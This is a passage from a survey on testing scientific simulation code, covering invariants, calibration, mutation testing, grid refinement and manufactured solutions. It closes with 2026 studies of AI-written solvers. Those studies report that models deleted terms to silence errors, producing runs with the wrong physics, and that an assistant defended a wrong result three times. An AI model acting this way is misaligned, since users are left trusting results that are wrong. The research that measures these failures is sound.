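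A tester can check metamorphic relations by comparing the outputs of whole runs, or check them for individual functions inside the program. Murphy and Kaiser's *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs* describes checking functions while the program is in use, on the data it is processing. Whole-run relations detected more faults in some programs, and function-level relations detected more in others. Patel and Hierons note that each type found faults that the other missed, which is a good reason to use both. Checking functions during use slows the program down, and the extra calls can interfere with its results unless the programmer isolates them.

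### Conservation laws and other invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold every time a correct program reaches a certain point. Many invariants come from physics. For example, if a pollutant does not decay, the amount in a river plus the amount that has flowed out must equal the starting amount plus the amount that has entered.

A balance check can detect only errors that create or destroy some of the quantity being checked. Suppose that in one time step the program removes 5 grams of pollutant from the main channel but, because of a coding mistake, adds only 4 grams to the storage zone. An assertion that compares the totals will stop the program because one gram is missing. If the mistake is instead an exchange coefficient that is twice as large as it should be, the program moves 10 grams from the channel to the storage zone. The totals balance and the assertion passes, although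 the concentration curve will be wrong.

The choice of invariant therefore matters as much as the choice of metamorphic relation. In the dispute over supercooled water, the useful check compared the temperatures of two kinds of motion, which depended directly on the faulty part of the code. Checking the total number of molecules would not have revealed the fault.

Unlike tests that look only at the final output, assertions can examine intermediate values. For example, an assertion could catch a concentration that becomes negative in one segment for a few steps before mixing hides it. It is unclear how much this helps in practice. Patel and Hierons found few studies of assertions in programs without oracles. Most researchers had assumed that assertions work at least moderately well and used them only as a benchmark or together with another method.

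Software can also propose invariants by recording what is always true while a program runs. Some of these are coincidences. If all the runs simulate summer, the tool may propose that water temperature never falls below 5 degrees. People have to identify and reject such proposals, and Patel and Hierons mention cases in which people misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

### Known cases and saved results

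Testing a program against a special case with an exact solution does not catch mistakes in the parts of the model that the simplification turns off. For example, Runkel's test of OTIS would not have caught a mistake in the exchange with the storage zone.

A second special case can cover that gap. Suppose the water is still, nothing decays, and the main channel and storage zone have equal volumes. The channel starts at 100 milligrams per litre and the storage zone at 0, and the exchange coefficient is 0.1 per hour. The difference between the two concentrations shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.2t), so after five hours it is 36.8, and the channel should be at 68.4 and the storage zone at 31.6. A program with the coefficient doubled would put the channel at 56.8, even though its pollutant balance is perfect.

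Two such cases still don't test how flow and storage interact. Testers can check this by choosing a solution first and then adjusting the equations so that it satisfies them, a technique used with tests of the order of accuracy.

Regression tests get their expected values from an earlier version of the program. They need no theory and take little effort to run after every change. Hiremath and colleagues report that most collaborative open-source scientific projects concentrate on them. If a programmer has only tidied up the code, the output should barely change, so the tester can set a much tighter tolerance than would make sense for a comparison with the exact answer.

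Tests that compare new output with saved output preserve any errors in the saved output, so they can fail when someone fixes the program. Suppose the pollutant program had the faulty loop when someone saved its output, so the expected value is 40.63. When a programmer corrects the loop, the program prints 36.76 and the test fails. A colleague who trusts the test may then undo the correction.

A saved result is more useful with a record of why anyone believed it was correct. If the 40.63 had come with a note that nobody had compared it with an exact solution, the colleague would at least have known which number to doubt.

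### Checking a sampler

When a tester judges a program with random output by the distribution of its results, the faults found can depend on which features of the distribution the tester examines. In one experiment that Patel and Hierons describe, the variance was more useful than the mean, but each statistic revealed planted faults that the other missed.

Such a test works only if the tester knows what the distribution should be, and in Bayesian statistics the program is usually written to find that distribution. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about a quantity before the data are collected. It then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior, which describes what is known afterwards. Most posteriors are too complicated to express as a formula, so scientists use a sampler, a program that draws random values from the posterior.

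Simulation-based calibration tests a sampler without anyone having to know the right posterior. It relies on the fact that a tester can invent data for which the true value is known. Suppose the prior for some quantity is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an instrument measures it with random noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. The test then goes as follows:

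1. Draw a value from the prior and treat it as the truth, say 0.8.
2. Simulate a measurement of that value by adding noise, which might give 1.4.
3. Give the sampler the measurement, but not the true value, and have it draw 99 values from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than 0.8. The count is the rank of the true value and lies between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat the whole procedure, perhaps 1,000 times, with a new true value each time.

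If the sampler is correct, the true value and the sampler's draws have the same distribution once the measurement is fixed. The true value is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, from smallest to largest. If the ranks are divided into ten groups of ten, about 100 of 1,000 repetitions should fall in each group, give or take 10 or so.

In this simple example, a formula gives the posterior as a normal distribution centred on half the measured value, with a variance of 0.5 and so a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the programmer enters the variance, 0.5, where the random-number function expects a standard deviation, the draws still form a bell curve in the right place, and no plot of them would look odd. But they are too close together, so the true value too often lies near or beyond the edge of them. The lowest and highest groups of ranks now get about 180 each instead of 100.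 Draws that are too widely spread would put too many ranks in the middle, and draws that are systematically too high or too low would put too many at one end.

A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior will pass this test, because the true value also came from the prior. To catch this error, the tester can rank a quantity that depends on the data, such as how well each value fits the measurement.

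Calibration also takes a lot of computing time. If one run of the sampler takes an hour, 1,000 repetitions take about six weeks on one machine. Many samplers produce each value by modifying the one before, so successive draws are similar. Unless the tester keeps only widely spaced draws, even a correct sampler may fail. Like other forms of verification, the test doesn't check whether the prior and the noise model suit the real instrument.

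### Planting faults

Researchers usually measure how good such checks are by planting faults, as Kelly and colleagues did in their study of tolerances. In mutation testing, a tool plants the faults by making many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. These copies are called mutants, and the tester counts how many of them fail the tests.

In most software, a test can detect a mutant by any change in the output, but in scientific software the change may be smaller than the test's tolerance. The table shows five mutants of the Crank–Nicolson program for the decaying pollutant, run with one-hour steps and tested against the exact answer of 36.79.

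| Planted fault | Output | 20% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign changed to plus | 100.00 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| End-of-step rate counted in full instead of half | 23.08 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| One step missing | 40.63 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Decay rate of 0.101 instead of 0.1 | 36.39 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Rates weighted 49 to 51 instead of 50 to 50 | 36.79 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

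Tightening the tolerance raises the mutation score from 40 to 80 per cent without adding any tests. But any tolerance that accepts the correct program also accepts the last mutant, because the mutant's output happens to be closer to the exact answer than the correct program's output of 36.76.

Shorter steps reduce the discretisation error that had hidden the fault. With steps of a tenth of an hour, the correct program is off by 0.0003 milligrams per litre and the mutant by 0.0034, so a tolerance of 0.001 separates them.

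In experiments with scientific code in 2009, Daniel Hook and Diane Kelly found that a few well-designed tests could detect many planted faults, and that reducing the error in the solution often helped more than adding tests. This is encouraging for scientists, who seldom have many cases with known answers. A tester with a fixed amount of computing time may therefore do better with one very accurate run than with a hundred rough ones.

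Mutation scores have two limits. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could reject them. Most of the others imitate typing errors, so a high score shows that the tests are good at catching typing errors. It doesn't show whether they would catch larger mistakes, such as leaving out evaporation or correctly programming a different method from the one intended, because these don't resemble a change to a single symbol.

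## Would those checks notice that the method had been replaced?

Most of the checks in the previous section test properties of the problem. A river neither creates nor destroys a pollutant that doesn't decay, concentrations are never negative, and moving a spill a kilometre downstream moves its concentration curve a kilometre downstream. These properties follow from the equations, so any sound method has to preserve them, at least approximately. The checks can catch a broken program, but a cruder method usually passes them as easily as the one the user asked for.

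Properties of the method concern how a program reaches its answer. They include the method's order of accuracy, the particular errors it makes, the amount of computing it needs and the intermediate quantities it calculates. Euler's method and Crank–Nicolson solve the same decay equation but differ in all of these.

The upwind program that flattened the pulse passes every obvious test of the first kind. If the tester moves the starting pulse ten cells downstream, the output moves the same distance. Doubling the starting concentrations doubles every value in the output. The total amount stays the same during each run. These results would hold in a river with any diffusivity, so these tests can't reveal that the program has added diffusion.

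Testing a property of the method can be just as easy. A user who asked for Crank–Nicolson on the decaying pollutant could run the program with a much too long time step of 25 hours. Crank–Nicolson then multiplies the concentration by −0.11 at each step, giving 100, −11, 1.2. Euler's method multiplies it by −1.5, giving 100, −150, 225. Both outputs are useless as predictions, but only Euler's grows in magnitude, so the user can tell the methods apart without knowing the right answer.

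### Cruder methods that break the rules

Some cruder methods do violate a property of the problem. *Revisiting Conservativeness in Fluid Dynamics* (2026) warns that a stable and consistent scheme can still put a shock, or sudden jump, in the wrong place if it does not conserve the right quantities.

The Burgers equation, u_t + u u_x = 0, is a simple model of a flow in which fast fluid catches up with slow fluid. If u is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the jump between them should move right at a speed of ½. One crude scheme changes each cell in proportion to its own value times its difference from the upstream neighbour. Just ahead of the jump the cell's own value is 0, and behind the jump the difference is 0, so the jump never moves. The total of u should grow by ½ per unit of time, so a balance check exposes the error immediately. A first-order scheme that tracks what crosses each cell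 boundary would pass the same check, however much it smeared the jump.

Molecular simulations are another exception. To hold the temperature steady, they use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the molecules' speeds. According to *AmberMDrun*, the simple Berendsen thermostat regulates temperature efficiently, but the resulting kinetic energies do not strictly follow the Boltzmann distribution that physics requires. The average temperature does not reveal this, so the tester has to check the spread of the kinetic energies.

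*Implementation and Validation of an OpenMM Plugin for the Deep Potential Representation* describes a test that Shirts proposed in 2013. The tester runs the simulation at two temperatures, T₁ and T₂, and compares how often each potential energy occurs in the two runs. The logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, plotted against energy, should be a straight line with slope 1/(kT₁) − 1/(kT₂), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The tester doesn't need to know either distribution. If a thermostat kept the average energies right but halved the spread of a bell-shaped distribution, the slope would be four times too steep. The Python package *physical_validation* checks both the kinetic energies and the sampling of configurations.

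Requiring the output to satisfy a property of the problem can also favour the cruder method. *Experimental Convergence Rate Study for Three Shock-Capturing Schemes* (2023) cites Godunov's classic result that linear monotone schemes, which never create new peaks or dips, are at most first-order accurate. A tester who rejects any overshoot will therefore rule out plain second-order methods such as Lax–Wendroff, though many modern methods reduce overshoots with nonlinear corrections.

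### Refining the grid

The user who fitted the upwind program to the river matched the measured pulse by entering a diffusivity of 0.0015, but the match depends on the cell length. The table shows the results of repeating the run with longer and shorter cells while keeping the Courant number at 0.5.

| Cell length | Variance of the pulse at t = 1 | Change from the previous grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0155 | |
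| 0.01 | 0.0105 | −0.0050 |
| 0.005 | 0.0080 | −0.0025 |

Halving the cells halves the change. Roy gives the formula for the observed order of accuracy when nobody knows the exact answer:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

Here f₃, f₂ and f₁ are the results on the coarse, medium and fine grids, and r is the ratio between successive cell lengths. For the pulse, p = ln 2/ln 2 = 1, so the program is using a first-order method. With a second-order method, the changes would normally shrink by a factor of four. Lax–Wendroff would give a variance of 0.0055 on all three grids, because its main error skews the pulse without widening it.

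Refinement also worsens the fit to the measured variance of 0.0105. If the changes keep halving with each refinement, the upwind results approach 0.0080 − 0.0025 = 0.0055, about half the measured value. This gives the user reason to doubt the fitted diffusivity as well as the method.

Roy ranks four criteria for verifying code, from least to most rigorous: expert judgement, the size of the error on a known problem, whether the error shrinks on finer grids, and whether it shrinks at the expected rate. A cruder method can easily satisfy the first three.

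Users can measure the order without access to the source code, as NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out. They can also automate the measurement. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), which uses language models to write equation solvers, measured the order of the generated programs and found that most were first-order. That alone doesn't show that a method was replaced, since a first-order program may be what someone requested.

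A program can converge at a reasonable rate and still be wrong. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, planted five one-line bugs in a correct program that calculates the electrical impedance between an electrode in heart tissue and a distant ground. The true value is about 93.95 ohms. Swapping the conductivities of tissue and blood gave 136.7 ohms, and leaving out a factor of 2π gave 590 ohms. The results of all five faulty programs converged as the grid became finer, so they all passed a refinement study.

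### Choosing the answer first

A tester needs an exact solution to check whether a program converges to the right answer, and how fast. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester chooses the solution first and then changes the equations to fit it.

This makes it possible to test flow and storage together, which the special cases in the previous section could not do. Consider a river with a storage zone of equal volume, and leave out dispersion. To avoid having to deal with the ends, bend the river into a ring of length 2π. If the water flows at speed 1 and the exchange rate is α, the concentrations C in the channel and S in the storage zone obey

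C_t = −C_x + α(S − C)

S_t = α(C − S)

The tester now picks any smooth functions, say C = 2 + sin x and S = 2 + cos x. These do not satisfy the equations. Neither changes with time, so both left-hand sides are zero, but the right-hand sides are not. The tester therefore adds a source term to each equation to cancel what is left over:

Q_C = cos x − α(cos x − sin x)

Q_S = α(cos x − sin x)

The chosen functions solve the new equations exactly. The source terms add pollutant at some points and remove it at others, which would make no sense in a real river. Roache (2019) argues in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that realism is irrelevant because code verification is a purely mathematical exercise.

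The tester adds the source terms to the program, starts it from the chosen solution and runs it until the output stops changing. The table gives the largest errors for three programs. One uses upwind slopes. The other two use two-sided slopes with Crank–Nicolson time steps, and one of these has a coding mistake that doubles the exchange rate.

| Number of cells | Upwind | Two-sided slopes | Two-sided slopes, exchange rate doubled (error in storage zone) |
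|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.0041 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.039 | 0.0010 | 0.71 |
| 160 | 0.020 | 0.00026 | 0.71 |

The upwind error halves on each finer grid, and the two-sided error falls by a factor of four. The error from the doubled exchange rate hardly changes, because the program is converging to the wrong solution.

These functions don't test the time steps, because they don't change with time. Replacing sin x with sin(x − 2t) and cos x with cos(x − 2t) would test the time steps too. Roache advises choosing a solution that exercises every term in the equations, and Roy adds that no single term should dominate.

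One manufactured solution can distinguish many methods. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which describes software that generates flow solvers, used one solution to test schemes of order 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and plotted the convergence rate of each. Only the twelfth-order scheme behaved oddly, probably because its error had reached machine precision. Halving the grid spacing should divide a twelfth-order error by about 4,000, so the error would soon reach that limit.

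Salari and Knupp tested the technique in a blind trial, reported in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000). Knupp secretly planted mistakes in a fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari then tested it. Roache reports that the trial had 21 cases, including one with no mistake, and that Salari caught all ten mistakes that would affect accuracy and several less serious ones. The result is impressive, but it comes from one program, tested by the person who wrote it.

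Order tests miss errors of the same order as the method, as Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan point out in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*. They also can't distinguish two methods of the same order. For example, a variant of the upwind program that uses the rate at the end of each time step instead of the start is also first-order, but with cells of length 0.01 it adds a diffusivity of 0.0075 instead of 0.0025.

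*Rigorous Code Verification* recommends comparing the size of the error on a particular grid with the size predicted by the modified equation, which also explains why a crude method looks believable. This comparison would tell the two upwind programs apart.

Manufactured solutions take work, partly because the program must accept arbitrary source terms. Roache quotes a reviewer's complaint that these terms are hard to produce and prone to error. He replies that algebra software can generate them and that one good solution can replace many simpler tests.

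The test also checks only the method that runs during it. A program that switches to a simpler scheme when its main solver fails may use the requested method on the smooth manufactured problem and the simpler one on a difficult real river. Refining the grid on the real problem could reveal the switch.

### When the order can't settle it

High-order methods lose their advantage where the solution jumps. In *Formulations for scalar boundedness in simulations of turbulent compressible multi-component flows* (2026), one scheme was eighth-order accurate on smooth problems but did not converge on problems with jumps, where a seventh-order scheme fell to first order. *Viscous Shock Capturing in a Time-Explicit Discontinuous Galerkin Method* (2011) reports roughly first-order convergence in a shock problem, and raising the order of the scheme did not help.

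According to *The RAGE radiation-hydrodynamic code* (2008), a scheme of order n typically converges at order n/(n + 1) at a contact, a boundary between two fluids that moves with the flow. That is 2/3 for a second-order scheme and 1/2 for a first-order one, a small difference to detect in a real calculation.

A low observed order is therefore weak evidence of substitution when the solution isn't smooth. When Dovelos ran FEniCSx, a widely used simulation package, with quadratic elements and no special refinement at the electrode's corners, the observed order was only 1.09, even though nobody had replaced the method.

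On a coarse grid, the observed order can differ from the true order because the formula assumes that one term dominates the error. If the error is 0.01h + h², where h is the grid spacing, the method is first-order. But with spacings of 1, ½ and ¼, the h² term is much larger and the observed order is 1.99. The observed order approaches 1 only when h is well below 0.01. Errors with opposite signs can also partly cancel, so that a result moves one way and then the other as the grid becomes finer. Roy, McWherter-Payne and Oberkampf, in *Verification and Validation for Laminar Hypersonic Flowfields Part 1*, saw this in the pressure and drag on an object in very fast flow, and had to find another way to determine the order.

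Random noise can hide the change in results between grids. With a first-order method, each halving of the cell size halves that change, and reducing the noise to match takes four times as many runs. For chaotic systems, *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library* (2018), about software for simulating plasmas, suggests checking whether the physical quantities of interest converge and running an ensemble of simulations with slightly different starting values.

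Some methods, such as samplers and neural networks that have learned to predict a simulation's output, have no grid to refine and so no order of accuracy to measure. Suppose a user asks for a sampler that follows the gradient of the posterior and gets one that proposes steps at random. Both can draw from the right distribution and pass simulation-based calibration, so the user would have to look at internal quantities, such as how often the program evaluated the gradient. If it never did, it did not use the requested method.

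### Which check finds which fault?

The table compares a coding mistake, equations that leave out a real process such as evaporation, and a correctly programmed method of lower order than the one requested.

| Check | Coding mistake | Wrong equations | Cruder method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of the total | Yes, if it creates or destroys material | No, if the balance omits the same process | Rarely, because most replacements conserve the total |
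| Symmetry and other metamorphic relations | Yes, if it breaks the relation | Only if the missing process breaks the relation | Rarely, because sound methods share the relation |
| Exact solution of an easy case | Yes, if the error exceeds the tolerance | No, because the solution comes from the same equations | Only if the tolerance is tight enough |
| Second program using the requested method | Yes, unless both programs share it | No, if both use the same equations | Only if the tolerance is tight enough |
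| Three grids, no exact answer | Only if it changes the order | No, because the wrong equations also converge | Yes, on smooth problems with fine grids |
| Manufactured solution with an order test | Yes, for most mistakes that affect accuracy | No, because the source terms come from the same equations | Yes, if the test runs the same method as the real calculation |
| Comparison with measurements | Yes, unless fitting hides it | Yes, unless fitting hides it | Yes, if its error is large and fitting doesn't hide it |

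Another option is to inspect the program. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically reconstruct the equations from a simulation's input file and compare them with the ones the user intended. This finds a missing evaporation term if the user's description mentions evaporation. The comparison includes the time-stepping scheme, so it could directly catch some cases where the method was replaced, but it doesn't assess the grid or the discretisation error.

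### Is a cruder method good enough?

A user might reasonably say that none of this matters if the answer is accurate enough. Someone who needs a concentration to within 10 per cent can get it from Euler's method, probably faster and with simpler code.

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a set of problems for AI-written solvers, compares each program's output with a hidden solution and sets limits on error and running time. In one case, its own solver had a relative error of about 10⁻⁹ and the limit was 10⁻⁶, so a program hundreds of times less accurate could pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) instead checked that its solvers' observed orders of accuracy matched their formal orders. Checking the order suits a user who needs a particular method, while limits on error and running time suit one who just wants an answer.

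Dovelos provides the best support for the objection. His checker calculates guaranteed limits on the error of a single output, whatever program produced it. A user who has such limits doesn't need to know the method to trust the number. So far, though, he has demonstrated it on one kind of electrical problem, which is linear and does not change with time. Most users can only test a few cases and hope that the error is similar elsewhere.

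An error that is small in the tests is often much larger outside the tested range. The Euler program's result is 5 per cent too low after ten hours and 24 per cent too low after fifty, when Crank–Nicolson is off by only 0.4 per cent. The error grows by a much larger factor in Dovelos's neural networks. One of them predicted the electric field from two inputs, and the impedance calculated from that field was within 0.0003 per cent of the true value in all the tests inside the network's training range. Outside that range, the error reached 2.8 per cent.

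The method can also be part of the scientific claim. Roache considers a developer who compares a model with measurements and declares it valid, without knowing that the code contains an error. The developer has actually validated the model plus the error, so other people who program the published model correctly will get different results. Likewise, the river's fitted diffusivity of 0.0015 matches the measurements only with the upwind method and cells of length 0.01.

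No tolerance helps if the study is meant to compare methods. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Crank–Nicolson is worth the extra computation, and the program runs Euler's method under both names. Both sets of results may be accurate to within 10 per cent, and they will be identical. The researcher will conclude from two runs of Euler's method that Crank–Nicolson is no more accurate.

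## How often does AI-written scientific code run and still give wrong results?

Several groups published counts in 2026, using tasks for which they already had a test oracle.

Song and colleagues built 220 such tasks, called MooseBench, for MOOSE, an open-source program that simulates heat, stress, flow and similar physics. MOOSE users write an input file rather than a solver. The file lists the terms of the equations, the boundary conditions and the material properties. Each entry stands for a known piece of mathematics, which allows the automatic comparison of equations described earlier. Experts wrote a reference file for every task to supply the intended equations.

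The three main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each wrote input files and then tried to repair them using MOOSE's error messages. After the repair, between 74 and 83 per cent of the files ran, but 39 to 40 per cent of all 220 ran with the wrong physics, about half of those that ran.

"Wrong" here means a score below 0.85 out of 1. The score is the weighted share of checks that a file passes, with larger weights for checks that catch mistakes that change the kind of equation. For example, a simplified task about a rod that is heating up could have checks for the time derivative (weight 4), heat conduction (3) and the type of condition at each end (2 each), for a total weight of 11. A file that only leaves out the time derivative would score 7/11, or 0.64. A file that only has the wrong type of condition at one end would score 9/11, or 0.82, so both files would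 count as wrong.

If the rod also contains a heat source, which has a weight of only 0.7, a file that leaves it out scores 11/11.7, or 0.94, and still passes. Files with wrong numbers can pass too. Among the imperfect files that models wrote without feedback, one in eight had mistakes only in coefficients or material properties, and these files scored 0.94 on average. The 40 per cent figure therefore leaves out some serious errors.

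The count of files that ran but gave wrong results may also include some errors that a user would have noticed. Song and colleagues counted a file as running if MOOSE finished normally, if it began solving before the first error appeared, or if no error appeared within two seconds. A simulation that crashed after three seconds would therefore count as running, and so would one that never converged. However, simulations with wrong physics often do converge. When Song and colleagues deliberately put mistakes into 30 simulations, all 30 converged.

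### Repairs that turn crashes into silent errors

In one MooseBench experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash had access to the MOOSE documentation and first wrote 92 files that ran, of which 56 reached the 0.85 threshold and 36 did not. With a round of repair and some automatic fixes to routine settings, 163 files ran, of which 79 reached the threshold and 84 did not. These changes added 23 acceptable simulations and 48 wrong ones.

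The models often got rid of an error message by deleting whatever caused it. MOOSE stops if a term refers to a material property that the file never defines, and deleting the term lets it continue. If that term is the time derivative, the simulation calculates a steady state instead of a change over time. In one elasticity task, the model deleted all the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0.

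Song and colleagues also tried telling DeepSeek to write a simplified version whenever the full simulation was hard to get running. On 20 tasks with several interacting processes, the number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16. One task was to simulate heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional steel part, but the model's file simulated only temperature, along a line. The experiment shows how easily a model can find a simpler simulation that runs, but not how often models simplify unasked, because DeepSeek was told it could.

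Repair had a similar effect on the analysis of climate-model output. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou et al., 2026) tested six models on seven tasks, mostly about water on land, in 168 runs. When the models wrote their own Python code, 111 runs crashed at the first attempt, 27 gave plausible but wrong results (silent failures) and only 9 were right. Up to three rounds of debugging stopped 61 of the crashed runs from crashing, but 39 of these became silent failures. The share of silent failures rose from 16 to about 40 per cent, while the share of correct runs stayed at about 5 per cent.

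Some of those failures may be harmless, because Zhou and colleagues counted a run as correct only if it matched the reference bit for bit. A referee asked whether they had separated real mistakes from rounding differences and equally valid analyses. The models succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when they had to combine ready-made analysis tools instead of writing code. But the bit-for-bit rule may favour using those tools if the reference results came from them too.

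### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort errors by their consequences, because a program can depart from its instructions without giving a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for a simulation of moving atoms with a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond is a benign error, which wastes computing time but leaves the result valid. A step of 10 is a loud error, because the simulation crashes. A step of 3 is a silent error, because the simulation finishes but its temperatures and energies are wrong.

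Park and colleagues tested a system in which several AI agents work together to calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid. Human experts graded the errors. Of 30 complete runs, 22 had no errors, 4 had benign errors, 4 had silent errors and none had loud ones. When a single agent did the whole job, 17 runs passed, 12 had silent errors and one had a loud error.

In four of the runs by the team of agents, the calculation stopped before it had quite settled. Three of the reports gave the unsettled value with a warning and advice to run the simulation for longer, so Park and colleagues classed the error as benign. The fourth gave no warning, so they classed the same error as silent.

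The wrong answers were often close to the right one. In a larger set of tests, Park and colleagues supplied the results of the computationally demanding steps in advance. Among the runs that reached the last stage, 17.8 per cent failed but produced a value within a factor of two of the reference. Having other language models review each step reduced this share to 7.5 per cent.

Running an AI agent repeatedly doesn't always reveal its mistakes. In one test of scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating atoms, a basic version of the agent failed 99 times out of 100. Every failed script set the same option wrongly and so subtracted the average motion of the selected atoms instead of that of the whole system. Taking the most common answer from ten runs would almost certainly have given the wrong result.

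Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) also tested LAMMPS scripts in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, using eight models and three tasks of increasing difficulty. Each model wrote ten scripts per task. In the table, a script counts as running only if it ran exactly as the model wrote it.

| Task (80 scripts each) | Valid syntax | Ran | Correct | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
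| Let an aluminium crystal settle at room temperature | 76 | 61 | 58 | 3 |
| Heat a nickel crystal until it melts | 69 | 26 | 23 | 3 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target | 48 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Only 16 of the 240 scripts, or 7 per cent, ran but were wrong, far fewer than in MooseBench. But on the hardest task, a script that ran was almost certain to be wrong. Typical mistakes were making the target the wrong size or miscalculating the gap between it and the projectile. To save time, Holbrook and colleagues ran each script for only ten steps, so some of the 16 might have crashed later.

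Two models were then given a tool that checked a script's syntax and tried a short run. Five of the six resulting scripts were correct. The sixth passed every automatic check, but its simulation box was 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. An expert found the mistake by reading the script.

### Wrong results with convincing explanations

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, a system of AI agents for astrophysics, on 18 tasks. Fourteen required calculations with CAMB, a standard cosmology program. Each one's score was the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve, or zero if there was no usable output. The average score was 0.85 when the system could consult CAMB's documentation and close to zero when it couldn't. The most common failure was code that ran and produced a plausible but inaccurate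 result.

The definition of a correct result was generous, requiring only that both accuracies be at least 0.5. Suppose the right curve is a single hump shaped like half a sine wave, and the system gets every setting right but returns a curve 50 per cent too high everywhere. Rawat and Flek's formula gives this curve an accuracy of about 0.66, so the run would count as correct.

The other four tasks were small research problems. In one, the system had to use the brightness of supernovae to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. A supernova can look faint because it is far away or because it is intrinsically dim, so the data can't determine the expansion rate without an independent measure of distance, and the best response is to point that out. Across the four problems, the system often gave physically inconsistent results without warning.

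*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how such errors look to a beginner. A researcher who had never used MOOSE worked with GPT and Claude models to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, from methane in a furnace. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, neither assistant produced one that converged. Building it in six stages worked, but several errors got through.

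The gas heats up by 970 degrees in the furnace, and its density falls to about a quarter of its original value. Both assistants at first chose a transport equation that ignores changes in density, which made methane seem to vanish in the hot zone. In one version its concentration fell to 27 per cent of its inlet value. This looked right, because methane should disappear where it turns into graphene. Switching off the reaction exposes the error, since the concentration should then be the same everywhere.

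In another version, graphene covered 98.5 per cent of the copper surface in half a second, about 200 times too fast. The methane balance was almost perfect, so the code would have passed a conservation check. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times with increasingly detailed arguments about the relative speeds of reaction and transport. A manual audit then found several mistakes, including an upside-down formula for the density of the gas.

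GPT had set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The researcher didn't notice for another 13 prompts, because the check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its speed. The gas would move at about 14.6 metres per second at the temperature of the furnace, so GPT may have used the wrong temperature.

This was one person's experience with one simulation, so we can't estimate a failure rate from it. But it suggests that asking an assistant whether its result makes sense is a poor test, at least for a user who can't judge the explanation.

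### Do stronger models make more silent errors?

Many people expect code from better models to crash less often and to fail by giving wrong numbers instead. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) report such a shift in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* They asked five models to write programs that solve scientific problems with quantum-computing algorithms, and compared the output with that of a conventional solver. Each run ended when the output matched within a set tolerance or after ten attempts, for a maximum of 800 attempts per model on each type of problem.

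The strongest model was GPT-5.2. The table compares it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Problem | GPT-5.2: failed attempts | GPT-5.2: wrong numbers | Qwen: failed attempts | Qwen: wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic spins | 45 | 17 | 72 | 36 |
| Dividing a network in two | 42 | 22 | 274 | 180 |
| Hydrogen molecule | 43 | 39 | 712 | 621 |
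| Schwinger model (particles and fields) | 670 | 478 | 742 | 244 |
| Fermi–Hubbard model (interacting electrons) | 762 | 1 | 792 | 3 |

For the hydrogen molecule, wrong numbers made up 91 per cent of GPT-5.2's failures and 87 per cent of Qwen's. But GPT-5.2 made far fewer of these silent errors, 39 compared with Qwen's 621. On the Schwinger model, GPT-5.2 gave more wrong numbers than Qwen, 478 compared with 244, because more of its code ran. On the Fermi–Hubbard model, the hardest problem, neither got far enough to give many wrong numbers, and three quarters of GPT-5.2's failures were programs that ran out of time.

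Part of the reported shift has little to do with science. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, failed mostly because it added explanations to its code when the instructions forbade them. A small change to the software that reads the answers might have prevented many of these failures.

MooseBench is more informative because Song and colleagues also tested three weaker or cheaper models. All the figures are for files that had been repaired using error messages.

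| Model | Did not run | Ran, wrong physics | Ran, score of at least 0.85 | Wrong share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.5% | 21.8% | 3.6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.9% | 39.1% | 35.0% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.9% | 35.0% | 39.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7% | 40.0% | 42.3% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 40.0% | 43.2% | 48% |

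The share of tasks that end in a silent error rises from 22 per cent with the weakest model to 40 per cent with the strongest. Among simulations that run, however, the share with wrong results falls from 86 to 48 per cent. On a fixed list of tasks, the stronger model produces more silent errors because more of its simulations run, but any one of those simulations is more likely to be correct.

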